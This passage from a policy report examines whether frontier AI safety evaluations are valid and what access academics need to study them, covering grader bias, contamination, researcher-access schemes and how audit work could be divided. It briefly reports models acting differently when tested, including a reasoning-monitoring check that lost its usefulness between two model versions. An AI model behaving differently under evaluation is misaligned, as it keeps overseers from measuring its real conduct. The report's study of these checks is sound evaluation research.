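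Weak agreement doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is bad, because a concept like bias may have several parts that vary independently. Desai and colleagues' finding about graders is harder to dismiss. They sorted benchmarks by whether a language model graded them, and found that having the same kind of grading strongly predicted that two benchmarks would rank models alike (a coefficient of 0.53), while having the same subject did not (−0.06).

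This seems to depend more on having a language model as the grader than on the open-ended format of the questions. The two usually occur together, but benchmarks that compare a free answer with a fixed key were hard to distinguish from multiple-choice tests. Evaluators who use a language model to read thousands of transcripts should therefore test the grader as carefully as the model being evaluated.

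### Leaked questions

Contamination, where a model has seen test questions in training, is another common threat to validity. Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, checked 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and found contamination in 13.8% of them. Contamination raised accuracy by an estimated 3 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the subject. Reddy works for a company, Health Vectors, but used only public interfaces and open benchmarks.

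*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) measured how contamination affected the scores of 47 public models. It calibrated its method on 74 small models given a known amount of leaked test material. Contamination mostly raised all the scores together and rarely changed which model ranked first.

That is reassuring for a customer choosing between models, but less so for a release team with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 20%, three extra points can move a model from 18% to 21%. On a test of dangerous skills, this causes a false alarm, which errs on the side of caution, but on a test of safe behaviour the same inflation could make a risky model look acceptable.

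Outsiders still can't reliably tell whether a particular company trained on a particular test. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested existing detection methods on models that had gone through several stages of training, and none could reliably identify which part of a benchmark the developer had used. On industry models, the methods could detect differences only between whole model families. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that even a clean result covers only past training, so someone has to repeat the check for each new model.

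### Do scores predict performance in use?

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) of the University of Oxford examined benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as GDPval, using results for 421 configurations of leading models. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis. The main tests used only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

The results depended on how Zhu defined validity. Zhu found no separate ability behind the work benchmarks, which suggests that they measure much the same thing as academic tests. Yet several underlying factors predicted the work scores slightly better than one general factor did when Zhu used simple linear methods, which fitted best, though methods built from decision trees gave the opposite result. Both analyses are also limited to benchmarks, since the scores that Zhu predicted came from other tests.

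*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) tested whether common-sense benchmarks predict how well models do on practical language tasks, and found that they do so unevenly. Improved versions of the benchmarks ranked models much as the originals had and barely improved the predictions. Repairing a benchmark can still change scores a lot. GPT-4o's score, for example, doubled on the repaired SWE-bench. A repair may therefore matter when a decision depends on a score threshold, even if it hardly affects the ranking.

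Researchers usually test a model through a programming interface (API), while most people use it through a chatbot that has its own instructions and tools. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that scores from the API don't reliably apply to the chatbot.

A benchmark score sometimes adds little to what people could have guessed. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), from a company and the University of Illinois, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict benchmark results without showing it any. They found that its predictions explained 50–89% of the true differences between systems. But these systems and benchmarks predated the model's training cutoff, so its training data may have included the results. On eight newer benchmarks, without sample questions, its predictions ranked the systems little better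 than sorting them by release date.

None of these studies compared a test score with records of what a model did for real users. Developers hold those records, so academics have mostly studied how well tests predict other tests.

### Which questions need frontier access?

Academics can study many questions using open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and the public interfaces of commercial models. Other questions concern a particular company's training, unreleased models or private records.

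| Subject | Open models or public interfaces are enough | Frontier access is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **What a test measures** | Do two tests of the same concept rank released models alike? | Does a danger test separate the strongest unreleased models? |
| **Scoring** | Does a public benchmark contain wrong answers or use a biased grader? | Did a developer's private grader score its transcripts correctly? |
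| **Contamination** | How much does a known leak raise an open model's score? | Did a company train its latest model on this test? |
| **Test-taking behaviour** | Can a method catch models that follow instructions to act differently? | Does an unreleased model act differently without any instructions? |
| **Prediction** | Does one test predict results on another? | Did pre-release results predict behaviour after release? |

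### Do findings from open models transfer?

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. That delay matters less for findings about tests than for findings about models. For example, a researcher can use two-year-old models to find errors in a test's answer key, and those errors remain when newer models take the test.

Some evidence suggests that broader findings last too. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after it, and their findings held in both groups. Zhu found that one general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the frontier benchmarks shared, close to the 72% Kearns had found earlier on a leaderboard of open models. The two studies used different benchmarks, so the match may be partly luck.

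However, the same pattern can have different causes. Among the open models, the general factor correlated with model size. Among frontier models, whose sizes companies mostly keep secret, Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Academics who correct only for size in open models would need another approach for frontier models.

Findings about contamination look less likely to transfer to commercial models. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* notes that the models academics train for such research are usually trained in one simple stage on a large, uniform set of text. Commercial models are trained in several stages on different kinds of data. The 74 models with known leaks were all small versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, so the same leak might have a different effect on a current model.

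Models' behaviour in tests can change even faster. For example, searching the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested lost most of its usefulness between two successive versions of Claude Opus.

Academics don't need special access to test whether their findings on open models transfer to closed ones. They could use open models to predict how a benchmark will behave on the next closed model, publish the prediction, and check it once that model is released. A few correct predictions would be much better evidence than a general argument that the models are similar. This wouldn't work for behaviour that appears only in unreleased versions or with the safeguards off.

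### What holds academics back?

Computing costs affect which tests academics study. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on H200 chips, which would cost around $3,000 if each hour cost $3. To keep the work manageable, they took at most 1,000 questions from each benchmark and left out any task with more than one exchange, including the long tasks in which agents break into networks or write software. AISI's long cyber tasks cost an average of $10 an attempt. At that price, running 53 models on 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost $530,000.

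Companies can also retire a model before a study is finished, or change it without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues developed a check for such changes that compares a model's new answers with its old ones, and it correctly identified 13 of 14 models. The check can warn researchers of a change but can't restore the old version. Researchers who use open models can avoid this problem by keeping a copy.

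Publication adds to the delay. Bean and colleagues' review came out in November 2025 and covered papers only up to 2024. Reddy's study appeared in March 2026 and included GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

Academics also advance their careers more by creating new benchmarks than by rechecking old ones. Other researchers may cite a popular benchmark for years, while a paper that corrects its answer key usually attracts less attention. Bean and colleagues found that the number of new benchmark papers rose each year, and only 7.7% of the benchmarks in their review improved on an older one. The review excluded lightly altered benchmarks, so this figure doesn't show how often researchers repeat one another's work. But Land and Bikel observe that people rarely revisit a benchmark's labels after its release.

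*Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommendations on AI evaluation from 52 studies. Applying a few of them to an important test would probably help more than compiling another list.

Companies fund some of the academic research on their own models and tests. One of Desai's co-authors acknowledges support from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and Desai did part of the work as an intern at Microsoft Research. One of Bean's co-authors has a grant from Meta, and another has a grant from AISI. Desai and colleagues still criticised a test that developers rely on, but company money could influence which projects begin, and readers couldn't detect that influence from the published papers.

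Governments can fund academic work on making evaluations valid. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) had support from a measurement research centre that Carnegie Mellon University runs with the US government's standards institute. It also had support from a bank's AI lab.

### Does the work arrive too late?

An academic study can take a year or more, while a developer may decide on a release within weeks. A study of a single model may therefore be out of date when it appears. It can explain past mistakes, but it may be too late to influence the release. But findings about a test can remain useful for years, because people often use a test for much longer than a model.

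BBQ, a test of social bias, is a good example. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased or may just reason badly. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ followed reasoning ability more closely than bias. Desai and colleagues confirmed this in September 2026 and noted that BBQ accuracy was often the only measure of bias in recent commercial releases. Slow research can't explain why developers kept relying on the test, because the 2023 finding had warned them three years earlier.

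Developers adopt academic work when it helps them. *Measurement to Meaning* shows Anthropic presenting GPQA as a measure of graduate-level reasoning and SWE-bench as a measure of coding by agents. OpenAI went further and repaired SWE-bench, which had understated the abilities of OpenAI's models. Developers have more reason to adopt a new benchmark, which gives them another result to publish, than a validity study, which may show that they should stop publishing one.

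Government institutes seem more receptive. AISI staff helped write the study of item response theory and the review of 445 benchmarks, though this alone doesn't show that AISI changed how it tests models before release. *Evaluation Cards* cites a statement from CAISI, the American centre, that evaluators should acknowledge the basic limits of measurement.

Academics can also prepare methods before anyone needs them. A release team with three days could run a ten-question test on every version of a model it receives. But someone would have to show beforehand that the full benchmark measures something relevant to the release decision, and that the ten questions can still distinguish between models as strong as the new one.

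## What access would let academics study the validity of frontier evaluations?

To check whether a test predicts how a model behaves in use, academics need records that only developers hold. Unlike release testers, who need deep access within days, academics can usually wait for these records, because tests often stay in use longer than models. They could work with data on last year's models, provided the data stays available and unchanged until the study ends.

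### What a validity study needs

| What researchers need | What they could do with it |
|---|---|
| **Fixed, labelled model versions** | Repeat one another's tests and compare results from different dates |
| **Item-level results**, with a transcript and score for each attempt | Find wrong answer keys, biased graders and shortcuts |
| **Output probabilities** | Measure scores with fewer runs, and check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy |
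| **A series of checkpoints** | See when a test score and the behaviour it should measure move apart during training |
| **Helpful-only versions** | Separate what a model can do from what it refuses to do |
| **Aggregate records of real use** | Compare a test's prediction with what happened |

Developers could label model versions with very little effort. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) suggests giving each version an arbitrary ID that reveals nothing about how the company built it. Researchers could then tell whether two evaluators had tested the same model, and whether the public received the version that outsiders had tested. The developer also has to keep the labelled version running until the study ends.

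Researchers can also draw the wrong conclusion if they don't know how a company trained its model. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) describes a researcher who published an explanation of a model's odd behaviour that assumed the developer had trained it on human feedback. Credible sources later told the researcher that the developer hadn't, which made the explanation irrelevant.

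Item-level results matter because a total score doesn't show which questions a model failed or whether the grader was right. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. Five samples show what a test looks like but are too few to check the scoring. If a grader marks 5% of answers wrongly, there is a 77% chance that five random samples contain no error. With 100 samples, that chance falls below 1%. The samples also go to the AI Office, not to academics.

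Usage records are the hardest to get. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) found that the developers it studied shared no information about usage trends. Users expect their conversations to stay private, but many validity studies would need only counts. Suppose tests predicted that a failure would occur in 1 in 10,000 tasks, but the true rate was 1 in 1,000. A random sample of 20,000 real tasks would then contain about 20 failures instead of two. The developer could publish that comparison, along with the model version and the scoring rule, without showing anyone a conversation.

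Someone would still have to check the counts. If the same language model graded both the tests and the records of use, its mistakes could make the two agree. Desai and colleagues similarly found that benchmarks with the same kind of grading ranked models alike. Ideally, people who didn't know the test results would read a random sample of the records under strict privacy rules.

Researchers can collect some of this data without the developer. Harrington and Vermeulen suggest tools that let users donate their prompts and the model's answers. They report that in social media research, data third parties collected this way proved more reliable than the data platforms supplied through their research interfaces. But people who are misusing a model are unlikely to donate the evidence, so donated records would suit research on ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong file, much better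 than research on crime.

### How many models are enough?

Suppose researchers have a pre-release danger score and a later rate of harmful behaviour for 12 models, and the correlation between them is 0.6, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. To find the uncertainty, statisticians usually convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is 0.69 here. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, so for 12 models it is 0.33. Taking 1.96 standard errors either side of z and converting back gives a 95% interval for the correlation from about 0.04 to 0.87, so the test could be nearly useless or very good.

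With 60 independent models, the same correlation would have an interval from about 0.41 to 0.74. Researchers could then be fairly confident that the test has some validity, though it would still leave much of the variation between models unexplained.

Checkpoints of one model share a design and most of their training, so taking five from each of the 12 models is a poor way to reach 60. If one model scores low on the test but still behaves badly in use, its other checkpoints will probably do the same, and the researchers will have counted a single exception five times.

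If 90% of the variation in both the scores and the outcomes is between models rather than between checkpoints of the same model, the 60 points carry about as much information as 14 independent models, using the common approximation 60/(1 + 4 × 0.9 × 0.9). The interval would then run from about 0.11 to 0.86, barely narrower than with 12 models. Few checkpoints would have a record of real use anyway, because companies don't release most of them.

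Checkpoints are still the best evidence on what happens during training, as in the case of Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning.

Even 60 separate frontier models wouldn't be fully independent, because companies train on much of the same public text and build each new model on lessons from the last. No single developer is likely to have 60 suitable models, so several would have to contribute data in the same format. This is a strong argument for a shared programme over separate deals with each company.

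A study of one model could instead compare predicted and actual rates for, say, 40 behaviours. This would show whether the tests had identified that model's main risks, but not whether they correctly rank models by safety.

Release decisions also distort the data. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results, so there is no public record of use to check those results against. Developers also fix problems that tests reveal. If a high danger score leads a company to add safeguards and few incidents follow, a useful test will look like a bad predictor. Researchers therefore need to know what the company changed between testing and release. For unreleased models, records of internal use could fill part of the gap.

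### Five proposals for access

Researchers have proposed several ways to provide some of this access. They differ most in who chooses the researchers.

| Proposal | Who decides on applications | What researchers get | What protects the developer | What protects researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research interface** (2023) | A board separate from the developer's own research | Stable versions, output probabilities, fine-tuning, related models | Tiers of access, confidentiality agreements | Older versions stay available |
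| **Safe harbour** (2024) | Nobody, for legal protection; possibly an outside reviewer, for account bans | The access they already have | Rules on reporting flaws | No lawsuits or bans for good-faith work |
| **Mediated programme** (2024) | An independent body | Models, data and internal documents | Vetting, secure environments | The developer doesn't choose its critics |
| **Mutual privacy** (2025) | Left open | Test results from a model they can't copy | Weights and design stay hidden | Test questions stay hidden |
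| **Secure access framework** (2026) | The developer, by contract | Anything from queries to weights, depending on the task | Expiring accounts, monitoring, secure environments | Agreed terms for good-faith research |

### A research interface

Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. Most evaluation research only required sending a model many prompts automatically and reading the answers. But some researchers who wanted to study abilities that only the largest models had gave up because they couldn't get suitable access.

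Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build an interface for trusted researchers. It would offer output probabilities, fine-tuning, stable model versions and more information about training. It would also include "model families", sets of models that differ in one respect, such as size or the amount of fine-tuning. Such a family could include versions with and without safety training. They left out access to a model's internals because it was sensitive and the methods that used it were immature.

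This would meet about half the needs of a validity study. Bucknall and Trager list checkpoints as a possible kind of access but don't include them among the features they recommend, and the interface wouldn't supply the developer's own test results or records of use. Another weakness is that the proposed board, though independent of the company's research activities, could still consist of the company's employees.

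Developers have offered academics much less since then. OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 in credits, which they can spend only on its publicly available models. AISI paid an average of $10 for each long cyber attempt, so $1,000 would buy 100 attempts at that price. A study of 12 models on 100 tasks, with each model attempting each task ten times, would cost $120,000.

The programme is also slow. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the company reviews applications every three months, and successful applicants get their credits four to six weeks later. Someone who just missed the June 2026 review would have waited until October or November for credits. By mid-November, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.2 Astra. The company also checks whether each proposal fits its research priorities.

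OpenAI can be far more generous to researchers who use its models to do science. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) announced free access to the company's frontier models for 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers. Studying the models themselves takes different data, but a company that can give away so much computing could probably afford a few dozen validity studies, so cost alone doesn't explain the $1,000 limit.

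### Permission to test

Researchers who study how a model responds to dangerous requests have to send it such requests, so an automatic filter may not distinguish them from criminals. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues) found that the terms of service of several leading companies often prohibited this work. A company could close a researcher's account, often with no formal way to appeal, and the researcher might then lose access for other projects too.

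One of the two proposed promises is a legal safe harbour, under which companies would agree not to sue researchers who work in good faith and follow the rules for reporting flaws. Researchers wouldn't need approval beforehand, but they might have to justify their work later in court. The main legal threats in the United States are the federal law against hacking and a section of copyright law that has hampered security research.

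With a technical safe harbour, companies would also agree not to suspend these researchers' accounts. This is harder because the company has to tell researchers from attackers. Harrington and Vermeulen describe two ways to do this. Researchers could register their plans in advance, so that staff can compare a flagged account's activity with its stated purpose. Or several trusted organisations could each get an access key for their own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. The second method seems better for universities, which already review risky research and could spare the company much of the vetting.

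OpenAI extended its legal protection to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a security company, announced a standard set of protections for people who test AI systems in good faith. CyberScoop compares it to a US Justice Department policy from four years earlier that ended criminal charges under the hacking law for good-faith security research. HackerOne's protections only help researchers who test the systems of companies that adopt them.

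The EU's Code goes further for some outsiders. Companies that sign it must let an adequate number of independent evaluators study models already on the market for free. They can't take legal or technical action against those evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as not misusing confidential user data. A company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. Academic papers usually take longer than that to appear, so the delay would rarely matter to a university.

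Of current arrangements, the Code offers the most useful access for academics, including chains of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards. But signing the Code is voluntary, and a company that signs doesn't have to provide this access for a model that counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, one it has already assessed.

A safe harbour alone would help researchers who study refusals, safeguards or the behaviour of released models, but not those who need checkpoints or usage records, because it wouldn't require anyone to give them the data.

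### An independent gatekeeper

Harrington and Vermeulen, whose work the Mozilla Foundation supported, object that developers usually decide who may study their models. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of outside testers for GPT-4 favoured English-speaking academics from the US, Canada and Britain. Harrington and Vermeulen also cite a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants. That impression isn't proof of favouritism, but it is hard for a company to rebut if it publishes little about how it selects people.

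One proposal is for an independent body to choose the researchers, distribute credits and authorise access to models, data and documents. In one version, a review board only makes recommendations and the developer keeps the final say. That would make refusals more visible but wouldn't stop a company from turning away a critic. The proposal's proponents think a law may be necessary, since some developers were reluctant even to work with AISI.

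Their legal model is Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. A regulator vets the applications, and an independent advisory body may help judge their scientific merit. The platform can refuse only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing the data would seriously endanger its security or confidential information.

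Two research groups have already tried to use this law to study AI. By early 2024, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had asked Microsoft for data that included public use of its Copilot assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Similar requests could give researchers usage records for AI products on large platforms. They wouldn't cover the tests that a developer ran before release, so researchers would still lack half of what they need to compare testing with use.

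A similar law for AI would also need a narrower exception for confidential information. Nearly everything in a validity study of a closed model is confidential, unlike the public posts that social media researchers often study, so a developer could use the same exception to refuse almost every request. The law could require the developer to offer a safer form of the data, such as counts instead of transcripts, before refusing a request, and let the regulator judge whether the offer is good enough.

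#### Public computing schemes

The National AI Research Resource pilot, an American programme that gives researchers computing power, shows how an independent body can control access to resources that companies donate. Researchers apply through the National Science Foundation. As of 2024, according to Harrington and Vermeulen, Microsoft had donated $20 million in computing credits. OpenAI had offered up to $1.25 million, including $1 million for research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society. That $1 million would pay for about eight studies at $120,000 each.

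The donors still set limits on the research. Anthropic gave ten researchers access for projects related to climate change and excluded evaluations of Claude, its own model. An independent body chose the researchers, but they couldn't use the donation to study whether tests of Claude were valid. Public money would avoid such conditions and would be especially useful for experiments on open models, where a lack of computing power is often the main obstacle.

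### Hiding the test from the developer

Developers worry that researchers will leak their secrets, but researchers also need to protect the questions in their private tests. If a company sees those questions, it can train its next model on them, even by accident. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne define a mutual privacy problem as one in which the developer and the evaluator each require some information that the other wants to keep private.

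An evaluator may need to know what was in the training data, which the developer wants to hide. The developer may want to monitor the evaluator's activity to make sure it stays within the agreed rules, but monitoring would reveal the test questions. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their most secret set away from the company's servers.

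Bucknall and colleagues compare the risk with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the company's cars detected official emissions tests from details such as steering position and speed, then changed how the engine controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

One solution is a trusted intermediary who sees both the model and the test. This needs no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control. Cryptography might give stronger guarantees, but Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that could prove a company wasn't recording the questions sent through its interface. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data hidden from the machine's owner. An early demonstration of this approach worked only for benchmarks and revealed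 the model's design to the evaluator.

Google DeepMind's 2026 pilot of double-blind evaluation is a promising next step, though one pilot doesn't show that the method works for long tasks with agents. The EU's Code has a simpler rule, which forbids companies from training on outside evaluators' tests without permission. That rule is worth having, but evaluators can't easily check whether a company complies.

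Secrecy also lowers the quality of the research. After METR's predecessor tested an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their models, but they think evaluators could get many of the same benefits from better access and information. An easy compromise for validity research is for academics to work openly with the developer on old tests that nobody relies on any more, and to save the expensive protection for questions still in use.

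### Matching security to the data

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examined the security risks of third-party access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). Drawing on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access adds to risks such as model theft, attacks on the model's safeguards and accidental exposure. They described the depth of access using Charnock and colleagues' levels, AL1 to AL3.

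Permission to change a model's internals was rated the most dangerous kind of access, while queries to the model and access to evaluation data were rated the least risky overall. Researchers can study much of an evaluation's validity with these lower-risk kinds of access, provided they get stable model versions and item-level results. Evaluation data still carries a high risk of accidental exposure, since a list of successful attacks would be useful to criminals, so researchers should probably read such transcripts in a secure environment.

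The ratings come from expert judgement and published incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. The ratings also don't cover records of real use, where the main risk is to users' privacy.

For each risk, Hurel and colleagues recommend technical, procedural and contractual protections, such as accounts that expire automatically, security training and rules on destroying data. The developer would be responsible for all the technical controls and would share most of the other duties with the evaluator. This division is sensible, because a small university group can't build a secure environment for a frontier model, but it makes the group depend on the company to build one.

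The framework doesn't create a body to decide who gets access. It concentrates on how to grant access safely and leaves that decision to contracts, perhaps partly because Google funded the project and developers took part in the workshops alongside evaluators and other experts. In May 2026 Hurel and colleagues found that there was no shared international standard and that access decisions were still "ad hoc". The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced that autumn were also separate deals with particular evaluators.

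### Answering the objections

#### Leaks

More access means more ways for secrets and dangerous material to escape.

Some material becomes less dangerous to share over time, so a company could wait to release item-level results and selected checkpoints until it has replaced the model with a much stronger one. That would be too late for a test that informs the model's release, but academics could still study whether the test worked. The most dangerous material, such as instructions for a biological weapon, should stay in secure rooms because it remains harmful after the model is replaced.

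For other data, researchers could send their analysis to the developer instead of receiving the data themselves. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a system in which researchers write their code using a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs it on the real system and returns the results. This protects the company well, but its staff can read the code first, so the method doesn't suit tests that researchers need to keep secret.

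#### Staff time

Making separate arrangements for each research group would take a lot of the company's staff time. As an illustration, 20 projects that each needed three weeks of an engineer's time would take 60 weeks in total. If the company instead spent 12 weeks building one standard dataset and then one week helping each project, the total would be 32 weeks. Most of the saving comes from doing the preparation once, so each further project would add one week instead of three.

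Companies that sign the EU's Code also have their own reason to do this work. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company can't know that accuracy unless somebody compares past assessments with what happened later. It must also update its safety report if new developments seriously undermine the external validity of its tests and so its case that the risks are acceptable. Academic findings could therefore affect a company's safety margin or require it to update its report, which might also make some companies less willing to help academics produce them.

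#### Friendly researchers

A company that controls access can choose people who are unlikely to embarrass it. Publishing the selection criteria, as the Code requires, helps, but broad criteria still allow a lot of favouritism.

A lottery would work better. An outside body could check that each proposal is competent and safe, then draw the winners at random, much as the researchers in Gujarat randomly assigned auditors to factories. The body should also publish the number of refusals and the reasons for them. Researchers can show good faith by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data, as Zhu did for the study of work benchmarks. That would make it hard for them to drop results that embarrass either side.

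#### Access that a company can withdraw

If a developer can end a study at any time, researchers may avoid questions that would annoy it. They also can't plan a three-year doctorate around data that might disappear after six months. But security experts want access to expire, because attackers can use forgotten accounts.

Developers and researchers can both get what they need if accounts expire but the data remains available. A researcher might have to renew an account every month, while the developer promises to keep the same model version and records available for three years. The contract could allow the developer to end access only for a serious breach of the rules, with an outside body to settle disputes. An independent archive could hold a copy of the item-level results and counts from the start, so that the study could continue even if the developer left the programme.

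A model is harder to archive, because its weights are the company's most valuable secret and running it requires expensive computers. The developer would have to keep old versions available itself. Without a law requiring participation, a company could still refuse to join, or join and later stop contributing new models. Researchers who depend on closed models should therefore repeat as much of their work as possible on open ones.

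## How should the work be divided?

Researchers have published two main schemes for dividing AI evaluation. One draws on how other industries audit risky products, and the other sorts AI tests by who should build them. Both deal mainly with tests that inform decisions, so they give less guidance on who should study the tests themselves.

### Lessons from other industries

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes to see when public bodies do the auditing themselves and when they leave it to private firms. From the pattern they found, they derived a three-step logic.

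The division of work should depend first on how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if the risks are uncertain, the product could badly harm people outside the company, the company's claims are expensive to verify, or the information is sensitive. For a critical audit, independence matters more than cost, so a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work. A company should pick its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the testing procedure is standard.

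The next step is to consider efficiency by asking who already has the staff, skills and access for the audit, or could acquire them fastest. Officials can't test every kind of radio device, for example, because there are too many. The last step is to match the audit's demands to the strengths of each type of auditor.

Stein and colleagues want public bodies to be directly involved in AI tests that concern critical risks, require grey-box or white-box access, and use sensitive information. They suggest joint teams of officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. Private auditors under public supervision would check companies' governance and security, and could also run standard benchmarks that need only black-box access.

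Access is a poor basis for dividing the work, though. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with its cyber filters off, which Charnock and colleagues count as black-box access. The test concerned a critical risk and its records could help attackers, so it meets the conditions about risk and sensitivity but not the one about access. Whether the risk is critical is a better guide here, and it favors giving the test to a public body.

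The answer also depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Stein and colleagues rated each industry from 1 to 3 on seven factors, including the four that make up criticality, and averaged the ratings. Accounting scored 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. AI's score ranged from 1.7, near the lowest industries, to 2.86, above the highest. Some of their measures are also crude, such as counting Google News results to judge public concern.

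Stein and colleagues say they did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works. They assume a regime is effective when its auditors suit its risks. But aviation may have so much public auditing for historical or political reasons, and an arrangement can last for decades without being effective. The pollution experiment in Gujarat is stronger evidence about how to choose and pay auditors.

### How many people would this take?

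Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU may need hundreds of auditing staff. They counted regulators' staff per billion dollars of industry revenue and scaled the result to the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. The ratio for medical devices gives 100 to 200 people, the ratio for aviation 600 to 900, and the ratio for nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000.

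The nuclear figure is the least convincing. About 40 people do those audits, and the calculation compares that number with sales of cybersecurity for nuclear plants, a market worth well under $1 billion, instead of the plants' revenue. Revenue is a weak guide in any case, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. If AI revenue quadrupled and developers released no more models than before, the aviation ratio would give 2,400 to 3,600 auditors for the same amount of testing.

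They also asked AI auditing experts how many people each kind of test takes, and 11 replied. Their answers suggest that automated benchmarks need one to three people for a week. If the risks prove serious, a thorough attack on a model by experts would need 10 to 100 people for a month. These are guesses from early 2024, but they at least tie staffing to the amount of work.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised non-profits and government institutes that test frontier AI probably had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. That is about as many auditing staff as Stein and colleagues recommend for one large jurisdiction. AISI, one of the government institutes, reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

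### Who should build each test?

Stein and colleagues think every type of auditor might help to develop audits, so they don't settle who should build which test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question and describes four approaches.

| Who builds the test | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Independent, secure, can use classified information | Expensive; doesn't help other evaluators develop |
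| An institute with contracted experts | Adds specialist skills; easy to oversee | Expensive; takes coordination |
| Outsiders with grants | Flexible; good for experiments and replication | Less quality control and public accountability |
| The AI company | Expert and cost-effective | Conflict of interest; less oversight |

The abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing between them, but the main text lists eight. Four concern the risk: the expertise needed to understand it, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency of the test, and whether the developer has an incentive to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: the model access it requires, its cost, the technical skills it requires, and how easily others can verify that the test works.

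Thurnherr and colleagues apply the criteria in two steps. They first identify the groups capable of building the test, then look for the most suitable of these, weighing speed and efficiency against independence. If a capable group has a conflict of interest, they ask whether a public body could detect a test that didn't work, and how long that would take.

They work through three examples:

- **Detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons.** The test would attack the model with something close to white-box access, and building it could require classified information. Government institutes should build it themselves.
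- **Help with biological weapons from public information.** The test would be an uplift study, comparing people with and without the model's help. Little of the information is classified, so institutes should fund several outside groups, and governments might also require companies to build tests that others can verify.
- **Misuse for cyberattacks.** The test would be a black-box attack on the model. Expertise exists inside and outside government, and the recommendation is the same as for the uplift study.

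The first recommendation is easy to accept, because almost no one else can access the classified information. The second depends on uplift studies being fairly cheap, which Thurnherr and colleagues expect because they involve no long technical process. But the experts whom Stein and colleagues asked estimated that, if the risks are high, studying how people use a model takes 10 to 100 staff for a month, which is more than a small grant would pay for.

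The cyber example is now the most outdated because it relies on most of the necessary information being unclassified. The American government now has a classified set of cyber tests, and evaluators may pay $50,000 or more for a single undisclosed flaw. Outside groups can still build tests from known flaws, but by these criteria a government institute now seems better placed to test for the most dangerous abilities, perhaps with contracted experts.

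The team included people from Apollo Research and SecureBio, which might receive such grants, and from AISI, which might award them. This is a reason to check the case for grants against the alternatives, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

### Should developers estimate the risk first?

A test result still has to be turned into an estimate of harm. A risk model does this by setting out the steps from an AI system's abilities to the harm, with a probability for each step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed who should build these models. Some participants wanted developers to supply at least the baseline risk models, and outside evaluators to validate, challenge or extend them with independent information.

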